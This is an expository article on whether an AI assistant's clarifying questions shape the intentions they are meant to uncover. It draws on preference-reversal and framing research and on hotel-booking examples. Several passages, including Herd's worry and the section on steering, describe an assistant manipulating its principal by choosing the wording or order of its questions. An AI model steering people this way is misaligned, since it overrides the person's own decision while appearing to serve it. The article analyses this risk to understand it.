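# Clarifying questions by AI assistants and how they shape the intentions they ask about

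## Why assistants ask clarifying questions, and the objection to relying on them

An AI assistant is a computer system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out instructions in ordinary language. The person it acts for and takes instructions from is its principal. Principals give underspecified instructions, meaning ones that several different actions would satisfy. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks its principal, before or during a task, to settle what the instruction leaves open. Some writers on AI safety think that asking such questions lets an assistant serve people well without a general theory of what people value. Research on how people answer questions about their wishes gives a reason to doubt this, because people often form their answers on the spot, and the form of the question affects what they answer.

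Underspecified instructions are common. For *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) drew 600 English requests at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used a language model to sort them by how much they left out. More than 23% lacked something so important that a good answer would be difficult without it. One user asked for places to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to them anymore. Many OpenAssistant users have practice in writing prompts, so Herlihy and colleagues suspect that novices leave out more. The language model could detect that a detail was missing from a request, but not whether the user had that detail in mind.

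### Intentions, preferences and values

The running example here is the instruction "Book me a hotel for the conference." An intention is what a person has decided to do or have done, in this case to have a room for the nights of the conference. A preference ranks one option above another, such as the hotel by the venue above the hotel by the river. Values, such as thrift or doing one's job well, are broader and last longer. A person's values, preferences and intentions need not match. Someone may value thrift and still not prefer the cheapest room, or prefer the hotel by the venue but not intend to stay there because their employer won't pay for it.

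*What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, a question posted on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, draws a similar distinction. Someone can have the goal that their parents are well looked after, and intend an employee to do certain tasks at work, without intending the employee to look after the parents. Similarly, an assistant told to book a hotel has been given that one task, not the rest of the principal's goals.

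The instruction does not settle which hotel. Suppose two have rooms, one across the street from the venue at $310 a night and one 25 minutes away by tram at $190. The principal may have said nothing about price or distance for quite different reasons:

- They omitted a detail. They have a bad knee, decided last week to stay within a short walk, and forgot to mention it.
- They never decided between price and distance. Their preferences are incomplete, which means that they leave some pairs of options unranked, and this is one of the pairs.
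- Their wishes conflict. Their preferences are incoherent, which means that they run in a circle or reverse when someone poses the same choice differently. Comparing nightly rates, this principal wants the cheap room; picturing the mornings, they want the near one.

The assistant receives the same six or seven words in each case, and if it asks, it may also receive the same reply, "the near one, please". The principal with the bad knee is reporting an intention they already had, while the other two may form theirs only as they answer.

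### Why asking seems to be enough

People wanted machines to act on what they meant long before language models existed. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a columnist recalls that the Symbolics Lisp Machine, an early computer for programmers, had a command called DWIM, for "do what I mean". When a command failed, a programmer could type DWIM and the machine would guess the intended command, which it got right surprisingly often.

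Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano has since called this intent alignment, including in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The definition is about motive, so if A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H in fact prefers oranges, A is mistaken but still aligned. Asking questions is one way to avoid such mistakes. On Christiano's account, A should decide whether to ask by estimating how much the choice matters to H, how confident it can be in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. A may also misjudge this, and fail to ask when it should have.

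The definition therefore separates getting an AI system to try to do the right thing from working out what the right thing is, and it leaves much of the working out to the system. Christiano still called the phrase "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he considered defining it part of the alignment problem. His fruit example does not address this problem, because H already prefers oranges.

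Seth Herd makes a more explicit case for asking in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Herd proposes that developers make such a system's central goal to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them, and to check before acting when the meaning is uncertain. He calls this "do what I mean and check". Such a system has to learn what people tend to mean by what they say, but need not learn what they want.

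Herd models the assistant on a good employee. When first asked to prepare a set of reports, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. If told to raise sales of one product, they do not do it at the expense of another. Even when the employee is quite certain that the boss deep down wants a vacation, they do not arrange cover for the next month without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision. In Herd's scheme, checking therefore corrects bad guesses and leaves the decision with the principal even when the guess is good.

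His main reason for preferring this target to human values is that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely and stably enough. A system that acts on its principal's values without consulting anyone has to make every trade-off itself, so it needs a consistent ranking of outcomes, including outcomes the principal has never thought about. An assistant that books hotels on instruction needs to know only how the principal weighs price against distance. It can make the booking even if the principal has confused views about money in general, and if they are confused about this trade-off, they can sort it out when the assistant asks. In his later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd is less confident that the approach is easy, but judges that instruction-following is already the main target in practice.

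Developers give similar reasons. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, directs the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. But in a March 2026 article on the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that agents, meaning assistants that take actions by themselves, are expected to fill in details on their own while keeping side effects under control. Anthropic, in a 2026 post on trustworthy agents, distinguishes gaps that an agent can close by looking something up from "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". It trains its Claude models on ambiguous situations and rewards them for pausing. The post adds that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

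### Current practice

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, describe clarifying questions as increasingly common in assistants, and developers' documents support this. ChatGPT may ask some before it begins "deep research", a search that ends in a written report, and OpenAI also lets the user edit the research plan. For applications that other companies build on Claude, Anthropic supplies a tool called AskUserQuestion. Claude writes one to four questions at a time, each with two to four possible answers. The application displays them, and its developer must add an "Other" choice for users to type their own answer. The code editor Cursor also has a multiple-choice tool, but according to a reply in the support forum thread *Cursor python sdk use*, the software automatically declines the agent's questions when a program runs the agent locally through Cursor's developer kit.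 The fullest figures on how often agents ask come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers about 500,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software vendor Cosmic, writing about the study, reports that on the most complex goals Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often (35%) to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed; 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Claude itself did the classifying, nearly all the work was programming, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

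### The objection

Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, illustrates the risk with a user who asks an assistant to recommend a restaurant. The assistant asks whether the user prefers meat or fish, somewhere elegant or informal, and at what price. The questions are reasonable, but the user ends up feeling that the assistant picked the restaurant. Banchio argues that the assistant's power lies in which questions it asks and in what order. This doesn't alarm him as long as the assistant serves the user's interests, but he sees a good deal to worry about when its owner earns money from advertising.

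The objection to relying on clarifying questions can do without the advertiser. It runs as follows:

1. On the point that an instruction leaves open, the principal often has no settled intention.
2. Where the principal has no settled intention, their answer depends in part on the form of the question.
3. The assistant chooses the form of the question.
4. So the assistant partly determines the intention that it then serves.
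5. To determine that intention, even partly, is a form of control over one's own target.

The argument applies even to an assistant that is aligned by Christiano's definition and tries throughout to do what its principal wants.

Much technical work on clarification assumes, contrary to Premise 1, that users already have a definite goal when the conversation begins. In the model that Herlihy and colleagues use, the chatbot cannot see this goal, θ. A query q is underspecified when it leaves the probability Pr(θ | q) spread over several possible goals. The chatbot should then choose replies that maximize the expected value of a utility function U(θ, C), where C is the conversation. A good question narrows the range of goals the user might have, but it cannot change the goal, because θ is fixed before the conversation starts. This describes the principal with the bad knee well enough, but it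 assumes a preference that the principal who never weighed price against distance does not have. The section "Reporting a preference and constructing one" covers how often people are in that position and whether they construct preferences while answering. If this happens rarely, the objection applies only to unusual cases of an otherwise sound practice.

Premise 2 needs separate evidence. Someone who has settled nothing might still give the same answer however they are asked, because their values decide the matter as soon as they think about it. The premise is true only if a frame, a feature of how someone poses a choice that does not change the options, sometimes changes the answer. For example, "Would you like to be able to walk to the venue?" and "Is a tram ride all right if it saves you $120 a night?" concern the same two hotels, and an undecided principal could say yes to either. The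 section "How wording, options and order change what people say they want" covers the experiments on people, and "What studies of AI systems asking questions have found" covers those in which an AI system asks the questions.

Claude's question tool fits premise 3 closely, since the model drafts both the question and the options. But the assistant shares control over how the question is asked. Its developer trained it to phrase things as it does, whoever builds the application decides whether to allow a free reply, and the principal can ignore the options or say how they want to be asked. Staying quiet wouldn't avoid the problem, because the assistant would then choose between the two hotels by itself. "Ways of asking that shape the answer less, and what they cost" discusses how much of this control an assistant can give up or hand to someone else.

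In the notation of Herlihy and colleagues, premise 4 replaces the fixed goal θ with θ(C), a goal that depends on the conversation. This follows from the first three premises only if the principal's answer becomes their intention. A busy person may pick an option just to dismiss the question, and remain as torn between price and distance as before. "Whether an answer removes the incoherence" discusses that possibility. A principal could also reconsider on seeing the booking. However, in an experiment with 180 people, Zheng and colleagues found that those who had answered clarifying questions were more likely to accept the assistant's response unchanged, including its errors.

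Premise 5 applies most strongly to proposals like Herd's. His system is designed to do what its principal has told it, would tell it now and will tell it later, so its target includes answers to questions it has not asked yet. If the form of those questions affects the answers, the system can succeed either by finding a hotel that suits the principal or by asking questions that lead the principal to settle on a hotel that is easy to find. Herd foresees that a system which took its goal to an extreme might manipulate its principal into scenarios the system prefers. His later post suggests standing instructions against coercion, but a polite question about trams is unlikely to count as coercion.

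"Control" may be too strong a word for this influence. A hotel clerk who mentions the tram before the price also affects what a guest decides, but few people would say that the clerk controls the guest. The stronger charge is steering, which means choosing questions so that the principal arrives at an outcome the questioner favours. "How much control the choice of questions gives" examines how far an assistant could steer its principal this way. A principal told exactly how the question had affected the answer might not mind, and might keep the room. "When an intention formed in answering is still the person's own" considers whether the influence would then matter.

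## Reporting a preference and constructing one

According to Premise 1 of the objection, principals often lack a settled intention. Whether that is true depends on what people do when they answer a question about their wishes. On the reporting view, they already have a preference and report it, perhaps inaccurately. On the construction view, they have no preference until someone asks, and form one in order to answer. The reporting view is standard in economic theory, while many psychologists have come to hold the construction view. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with small bets.

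### What a question is worth when the preference already exists

On the reporting view, an answer is evidence about something that was true before the question, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a temperature. The chatbot model of Herlihy and colleagues, with its hidden goal θ, treats answers this way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of each goal after an instruction q and an answer a:

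Pr(θ | a, q) = Pr(a | θ, q) × Pr(θ | q) / Σ Pr(a | θ′, q) × Pr(θ′ | q)

The sum runs over every goal θ′ the principal might have, and Pr(a | θ, q) is the probability that a principal with goal θ gives the answer a. Suppose that before asking, the assistant assigns a 60% probability to its principal wanting the near hotel and 40% to the cheap one, and that principals name the hotel they want nine times in ten, whichever hotel that is. If the principal says "the near one", the probability that they want it rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. If they say "the cheap one", the probability that they want that hotel rises from 40% to about 86%.

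To decide whether to ask, the assistant compares what it can expect to achieve with an answer and without one. Asking pays if

Σ Pr(a | q) × max E[U(b, θ) | a, q] − c > max E[U(b, θ) | q]

Here b is a booking, U(b, θ) is its value to a principal with goal θ, c is the value lost by asking the question, and E is the expected value. The assistant picks the best booking after each possible answer on the left side, and picks once without an answer on the right.

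Suppose a right booking is worth 10 to the principal, a wrong one is worth 2, and asking the question subtracts 1 for time and patience. Guessing "near" yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Asking yields 10 − 1 = 9 if the answers are always accurate. If the answers carry no information, the assistant books the near hotel anyway, and asking yields 6.8 − 1 = 5.8.

| How often principals name the hotel they want | Expected value of asking | Gain over guessing |
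|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | +2.2 |
| 90% | 8.2 | +1.4 |
| 72.5% | 6.8 | 0 |
| 50–60% | 5.8 | −1.0 |

In the bottom row the answer is useless, because after hearing "cheap" the assistant would do no better by booking the cheap hotel. Christiano's advice on when to ask fits this calculation. The gap between 10 and 2 is how much the choice matters, the 60% is the assistant's confidence, and the 1 is the annoyance.

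The reporting view can also account for framing, by treating it as a calibration problem. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you like to be able to walk to the venue?" Everyone who wants the near hotel says yes, but so do half of those who want the cheap one. A "yes" then raises the probability of "near" only to 75%, while a "no" makes "cheap" certain. An assistant that knows about this tendency can correct for it, and asking still yields 7.4.

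On the construction view, the principal has no existing goal θ for the answer to match, so the 60% in the same calculation is at best a forecast of what they will say. If the principal settles on whichever hotel they name, and this makes it the right one, then every answer is accurate and asking yields 9 however the assistant words the question. A developer who checked whether principals got the hotel they had asked for would find that they always did, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the question had measured an existing preference accurately.

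### The case for construction

In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used an old story about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of people's values. The psychologist Paul Slovic quotes it at the start of his review, *The Construction of Preference* (1995). The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist like body temperature, and people report them as best they can, possibly with bias. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. Both umpires fit the reporting view and differ only in how accurate they think they are. The third says of pitches, "they ain't nothing till I call them". Tversky and Thaler thought he best fitted the research they had reviewed.

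Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Knowing What You Want* (1980), accept that careful questioning can bring out reasonably well-defined opinions without adding anything to them. But when people do not know what they want, the way they are asked can become a major force in shaping the values they express. It may confuse them, which produces random error, or hint at a correct answer, which produces systematic error. It may also suggest that their opinion is clearer and more coherent than it is, so that they give too extreme a judgment. A question that offers two hotels as the possible answers can do this without favouring either, because it implies that the principal has a view on the matter. People who then rely on their answer may act when they should have been cautious, or fail to examine a poorly formed view that needed more thought.

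To test between the two views, researchers need a result that the reporting view rules out. The usual candidate is a failure of procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared this with weighing. Someone can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on a pan balance or by weighing each separately on a scale. Both methods give the same order because each object has a weight. If a person ranks the same options in opposite orders when asked in two equivalent ways, at least one of the rankings does not simply report an order that already existed.

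### Preference reversals

In 1968, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein observed that people rated bets, and chose between them, mainly by the chances of winning and losing, but priced them mainly by the sums they could win or lose. It should therefore be possible, they reasoned, to design two bets such that a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), they reported this result from the laboratory. They then took the experiment to the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, published in 1973. A typical pair of bets there was:

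- The P bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The $ bet, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

A chip was worth 25 cents. Both bets return 9 chips on average, so a gambler who goes by the average has no reason to favour either. Each participant first chose between the bets and later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

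A person who stands by both answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they value the $ bet at 15 chips and the P bet at 8. An experimenter sells them the $ bet for 15, swaps it for the P bet, which they prefer when choosing, and buys the P bet back for 8. They again hold neither bet but have 7 fewer chips, and the experimenter can repeat the cycle. Some participants in the 1971 experiments persisted in the pattern, and Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that the experimenters could use them as a "money pump" in this way.

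Their explanation was that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such natural starting point.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed their experiments for *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artifacts, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions and for changes in participants' income, let people declare indifference, tested whether they were bargaining when they named a price, and had economists run the sessions. The reversals remained. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel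 raised the payoffs in 1982 and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. That same year, Reilly, who suspected that participants had not understood the task, put the money on a desk in front of them and increased the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals than Grether and Plott had, but still many.

A reversal could come about in two ways. The person's preferences might be circular, in which case any good method of asking would reveal this, or different methods of asking might produce different preferences. To tell these apart, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, added a third option, a fixed sum of cash, X. Write H for the bet with the high probability of winning, L for the bet with the low probability and the large prize, and C(H) and C(L) for the prices a person gives them. In a reversal, the person chooses H over L but sets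 C(L) above C(H). If each price were worth exactly as much to the person as its bet, their preferences would have to be circular: C(H) is as good as H, which they prefer to L, which is as good as C(L), which is more money than C(H). The experimenters therefore looked at cases where X lay between the two prices and checked how the person chose between X and each bet.

| Choice between L and X | Choice between H and X | Diagnosis |
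|---|---|---|
| L | X | Preferences run in a circle |
| X | X | The price of L was too high |
| L | H | The price of H was too low |
| X | H | The price of L was too high and that of H too low |

"Too high" and "too low" here mean relative to the person's own choices. They do not imply that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it. The experiment produced the usual rate of reversals, between 40% and 50%. Only about 10% of the reversals came from intransitive, or circular, preferences. The rest violated procedure invariance, and nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing L alone.

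Most participants who reversed their preferences were consistent when they only made choices, but contradicted themselves when they had to name a price. This supports the construction view more than circular preferences would have, because a person with circular preferences still has preferences and could report them when asked.

Tversky and colleagues explain the overpricing by scale compatibility: people give more weight to a feature of an option when they have to answer in the same units as that feature. A price is in dollars, so the dollar prize counts for more. The explanation predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money, and in a related experiment by Slovic, Griffin and Tversky the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. It also predicts reversals between options that don't involve chance. Offered $1,600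 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

Other experiments compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. In one experiment Slovic reports, 67% of respondents chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved lives more cheaply. When other groups instead filled in a missing cost or number of casualties, their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed that people who are choosing look for a reason and find one in the most important feature, whereas people filling in a number have to work out a trade-off. In a similar experiment with cleaner air and a better computer, people tended to choose the air but put a higher money value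 on the computer, and 41% of them reversed their preference between the two tasks.

For the hotel booking, "Which of these two would you like?" is a choice question, and "How much more a night would you pay to be across the street?" is a matching question. The nearer hotel costs $120 more a night. The principal could choose it in answer to the first question but say $70 in answer to the second, which implies a preference for the cheaper hotel. Both are sensible clarifying questions, and neither hints at an answer.

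### Replies in defence of existing preferences

Plott later gave the fullest reply. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, he conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he kept the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much. About a decade after his experiments with Grether failed to remove reversals, he had begun to argue that such results come from people who are new to a task. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he set out his discovered preference hypothesis, which is that each person has coherent preferences but needs practice and incentives to find out what they are. As the economist Robert Sugden explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Plott expected various biases to affect behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, but thought that with enough experience people would make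 considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences.

Market experiments gave him some support. Trading alone did not remove reversals, which Knez and Smith still observed in 1986 when they let participants trade bets with one another. But Chu and Chu (1990) and later Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and Slovic writes that these markets finally eradicated the effect. Collins and James (2015) more cautiously say that Cox and Grether reduced it.

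Even if reversals were removed completely, the dispute would remain open. Someone who loses money each time they contradict themselves has a strong reason to become consistent, and they might do so by discovering what they wanted all along or by adopting a rule and sticking to it. Sugden, Cubitt, Loomes and Starmer tested Plott's hypothesis on other departures from the standard theory of choice under risk, and found that these often persisted after repeated practice with real money, sometimes in markets. A principal usually answers a clarifying question once, without penalty and before seeing the result, which differs from the conditions that removed reversals. Plott's hypothesis fits a consultant who books a hotel every week much better than it fits someone going to their first conference.

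Kahneman also had a methodological complaint, writing in 1996 that Plott kept the assumption that people are rational by treating their rationality as hidden whenever they failed to show it. He compared this with a science of vision that studied only illusions and assumed accurate sight needed no explanation. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. If he is right, consistent answers need explaining too, and may come from the same processes as reversals.

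Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, offered another defence in 2008. He argued that researchers had concentrated on how preferences are constructed and neglected inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike something that may lie dormant until a person encounters it. A principal who has never slept above a tram line may already be disposed to hate it. The assistant can then be right or wrong about the preference, but asking is a poor way to learn it because the principal does not know it either. The reporting view requires both that the preference exists and that the person has access to it, and Simonson's argument supports only the first requirement.

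### Stable attitudes under unstable numbers

Kahneman himself did not think that everything underneath an answer was unstable. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), he, Ritov and Schkade argue that people have fairly stable attitudes, meaning degrees of liking or disliking, which they express in whatever form a question demands. They write an answer X as a sum of three parts:

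X = A + S + e

A is the person's underlying valuation, S is a component specific to the kind of response, and e is error. The claim is that A accounts for much more of the variation in answers than S does.

One of their main examples is an experiment with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum, who judged 37 public issues, such as a threat to the peregrine falcon from pollution. Each visitor said either how much they would pay towards a remedy, how strongly they supported it, how important the problem was, or how much satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four questions produced much the same ranking of the issues, with rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The reliability of each question was between 0.85 and 0.90, so changing the question altered the ranking little more than repeating the same question would have.

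A study of 899 adults eligible for jury service had a similar result. They judged 28 cases of harm from faulty products by how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, how severely it deserved punishment, or how many dollars it should pay in punitive damages. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.80 to 0.92. The response-specific part S also appeared in a related experiment, where people awarded different sums against large and small firms, although the firm's size did not affect their outrage or how severely they wanted to punish it.

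These are rankings of group averages, and Kahneman and colleagues caution that the correlations need not hold within one person's answers, whereas an assistant has one principal at a time. The evidence also comes only from hypothetical questions about public issues. They also argue that attitudes are not preferences in the economist's sense. People form an attitude to one thing at a time, and their separate attitudes to two things do not always predict which they would choose, because comparing them can make different features stand out. Answering the hotel question requires such a comparison.

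The equation helps show when the form of a question matters. If the principal likes the near hotel far more than the cheap one, the difference in A outweighs any difference in S, and every reasonable question gets the same answer. If they like the two about equally, S or e decides the answer. Defenders of clarifying questions can reasonably say that this matters little for many everyday choices, since the principal would be about equally happy in either hotel. It matters more when two options are close because there are strong reasons for each, as when a treatment would lengthen a patient's life but make it worse. Either decision could then involve a serious loss, and a small influence from the question could determine which loss it is.

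In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Elke Weber and Eric Johnson argue that people construct preferences from material already in memory, rather than retrieving a stored ranking or starting from nothing each time. People put a series of queries to their memory, mostly without noticing, such as what they liked about similar places or what went wrong last time. The order of the queries affects what comes to mind, because recalling one set of considerations temporarily suppresses others. For example, people look for good points first when asked to pick one of three CDs, but for bad points first when asked to reject one. Measuring a preference can also change it, which the Bayesian model does not allow for. Weber and Johnson cite research in which people who had answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a personal computer were about a third more likely to have bought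 one months later.

### Which preferences are likely to exist beforehand

Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, cars and surgical treatments. He does not claim that people construct every preference. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, gives a reason to expect people to construct some preferences and not others. People cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to derive specific preferences from more basic values, and look for cues as they do so. The less familiar the situation, the more of this they have to do on the spot.

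A preference is most likely to exist before the assistant asks about it when the person has made the same choice many times and lived with the results, as with an aisle or a window seat. It is also likely to exist when a single consideration settles the matter, such as a nut allergy or a bad knee, or when the person has already thought the choice through. It is least likely to exist when the choice trades off things the person has never had to compare. Questions about sums of money need particular caution, because Kahneman and colleagues find that dollar answers are less precise than ratings and easier to bias. A person may know that they like to walk to work but have no idea how much more they would pay per night to stay closer.

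Claude Code, at least, asks more questions on complex tasks than on simple ones, so assistants may ask most often where preferences are least settled. But a complex task can also raise simple questions that the principal can answer from memory or by checking, such as which of two folders holds the current version of a file. The experiments on bets and public issues show that intelligent adults with money at stake will give definite answers on points they haven't decided. They don't show what share of ordinary instructions leave such a point open.

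### Why one answer cannot settle it

Suppose the principal replies, "The near one, please." If 60% of principals already want the near hotel and report this accurately, the probability of this reply is 60%. If no principal has a preference beforehand, but the question's wording leads 60% of them to construct one for the near hotel, the probability is also 60%. By Bayes' rule, a reply that is equally probable under both hypotheses is not evidence for either over the other. Asking a thousand principals the same question doesn't help, since about 600 will say "near" in both cases. A principal's sounding sure doesn't help much either, if a question can itself suggest a clarity that was not there before.

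Varying the wording of a question helps show whether principals are reporting a preference or constructing one. A developer could randomly assign principals to one of two wordings of a question about hotels, one that mentions walking to the venue and one that mentions saving $120 a night. If principals have fixed preferences and report them accurately, the share who end up with the hotel nearer the venue will be the same in both groups, apart from chance. If it is 75% in one group and 45% in the other, at least 30% of principals would have answered differently under the other wording. Equal shares would be weaker evidence of fixed preferences, because shifts in opposite directions could cancel out.

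A gap like this shows that principals don't always report a fixed preference accurately, but they might still have one and misreport it under one wording or both. To test whether they have a fixed preference, a researcher has to ask the same person the question in both wordings, and repeat one wording to find out how often they change their answer through carelessness alone. If the answers conflict, the researcher can point this out and see what the person does.

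Kahneman described two informal trials of this kind in letters to Sugden in 2015. In one, people were asked whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing the original, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. Those who were asked about the lost ticket first and declined to buy another often changed their minds when asked about the lost cash. Those asked in the opposite order kept to their decision to buy. Kahneman inferred that people regarded the answer about cash as more truly theirs, as one would expect on the reporting view if the lost ticket had distorted an existing preference. In the other trial, the two questions described the same policy, one by the lives it would save and the other by the lives it would lose. Kahneman wrote that "preference is gone" in this case. People who saw that their answers conflicted were "dumbfounded", and neither answer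 seemed to them the real one.

Sugden doubts that the test is this clean. Which answer a person considers truer may depend on the situation in which they are asked, so a question meant to settle the matter could introduce a frame of its own. To avoid relying on such judgments, researchers could give two groups different wordings, then let both practise with real consequences. If people discover their preferences, the groups' answers should converge, whereas if they construct them, each group could become consistent while still differing from the other. Some evidence on anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on a later valuation, favours construction. Weber and Johnson report that the effect persists despite incentives for accuracy, experience and market feedback.

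An assistant making a single booking has fewer ways to find out whether the user is reporting a preference or constructing one. It can ask a second time in a different form. But if the first question brought to mind the reasons for staying near the venue, those reasons will still be easy to recall a minute later, and the two answers may agree only because the questions came close together. In one study of environmental values that Kahneman and colleagues describe, the researchers waited two weeks between the two forms of the question, but an assistant that waited that long might find the nearby hotel full.

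## How wording, options and order change what people say they want

A principal who has never weighed price against distance might still name the same hotel however the assistant asked. To find out how often this happens, researchers present the same choice in different forms to separate groups and compare the answers. The preference reversals described earlier appear when people switch from choosing to pricing. In most of the experiments below, researchers ask for the same kind of answer throughout and change something smaller: the wording, the list of options, what people think about first, or which option they get if they do nothing.

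### Gains and losses

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a classroom questionnaire that asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same programmes, since saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 to die. In the first group 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% in the second.

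Their explanation comes from prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose that saving x lives has a value of √x and losing x lives has a value of −√x. When the wording is about lives saved, the certain programme has a value of √200, or about 14.1, and the gamble has a value of ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2. When the wording is about deaths, the certain programme has a value of −√400, or −20, and the gamble has a value of −⅔ × √600, or about −16.3. The certain programme has the higher value in the first case and the gamble does in the second, because the reference point has moved from 600 deaths to none.

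An assistant could reproduce this problem with hotel prices. Suppose the near hotel normally costs $310 a night, or $270 if booked today, and there is a one-in-three chance that a sale next week will cut the price to $190. The assistant could ask, "Would you like to save $40 a night for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving $120?" It could also ask, "Would you like to pay $80 a night over the sale price for certain, or take a two-in-three chance of paying $120 over it?" If principals respond as the students did, more will book today after the first question than after the second.

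Prospect theory also holds that losses affect people more than gains of the same size, so a difference between two options seems larger when presented as a disadvantage of one than as an advantage of the other. This applies even when nothing is uncertain, as with the original two hotels. "You could save $120 a night, but you'd lose 50 minutes a day on the tram" should make the near hotel more appealing, while "You could save 50 minutes a day, but you'd pay $120 a night more" should make the cheap one more appealing.

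The disease problem has held up well, although later effects are smaller than the first one. In 2014, 36 research teams repeated it as part of a project to test well-known findings, and their combined estimate was between 53% and 67% of the size of the original 1981 effect (Gaines, 2025, *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*). Gaines put a version to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020, asking them to imagine being in charge of loosening their state's pandemic rules. The certain option was only about five percentage points more popular when he described lives saved than when he described deaths, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. But his result was unusual. He compared it with eleven other estimates made during the pandemic, and most were at least as large as the estimate from the 36 teams, though none was as large as the 1981 effect.

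One criticism of the original problem is that its descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 deaths, while the description of the gamble covers both outcomes, so people may be reacting to the omission. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with a sample of 1,697 people that closely matched the US Census. Mismatched descriptions accounted for part of the effect, but DeKay still found an effect among the 477 participants who chose between completely described options, where earlier work had suggested there would be none. *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports an experiment with 807 people in which the effect was smaller at probabilities close to 0 or 1 than at middling ones like one in three, but still sizeable.

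All of these replications included at least one risky option, so they support the prediction about booking today or waiting for a sale more directly than the one about trams.

### The other options on the list

People tend to favour whichever option is in the middle, which psychologists call the compromise effect. If the assistant adds a third hotel to its question, a suite in the conference building at $450 a night, the near hotel becomes the middle option in both price and distance. If it instead adds a hostel at $90, an hour away by bus, the cheap hotel becomes the middle option. One explanation for the effect is that a middle option is easy to justify. Another is that the extremes each have one large disadvantage, and people weigh disadvantages heavily.

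In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky showed that adding an option can change how people choose between the existing ones. People offered a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly between them. When a $470 camera was also available, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's share of all choices rose from 50% to 57%, and its share among people who chose one of the two original cameras rose from 50% to 72%. The second measure is the better guide to whether a third option affects how people compare the first two.

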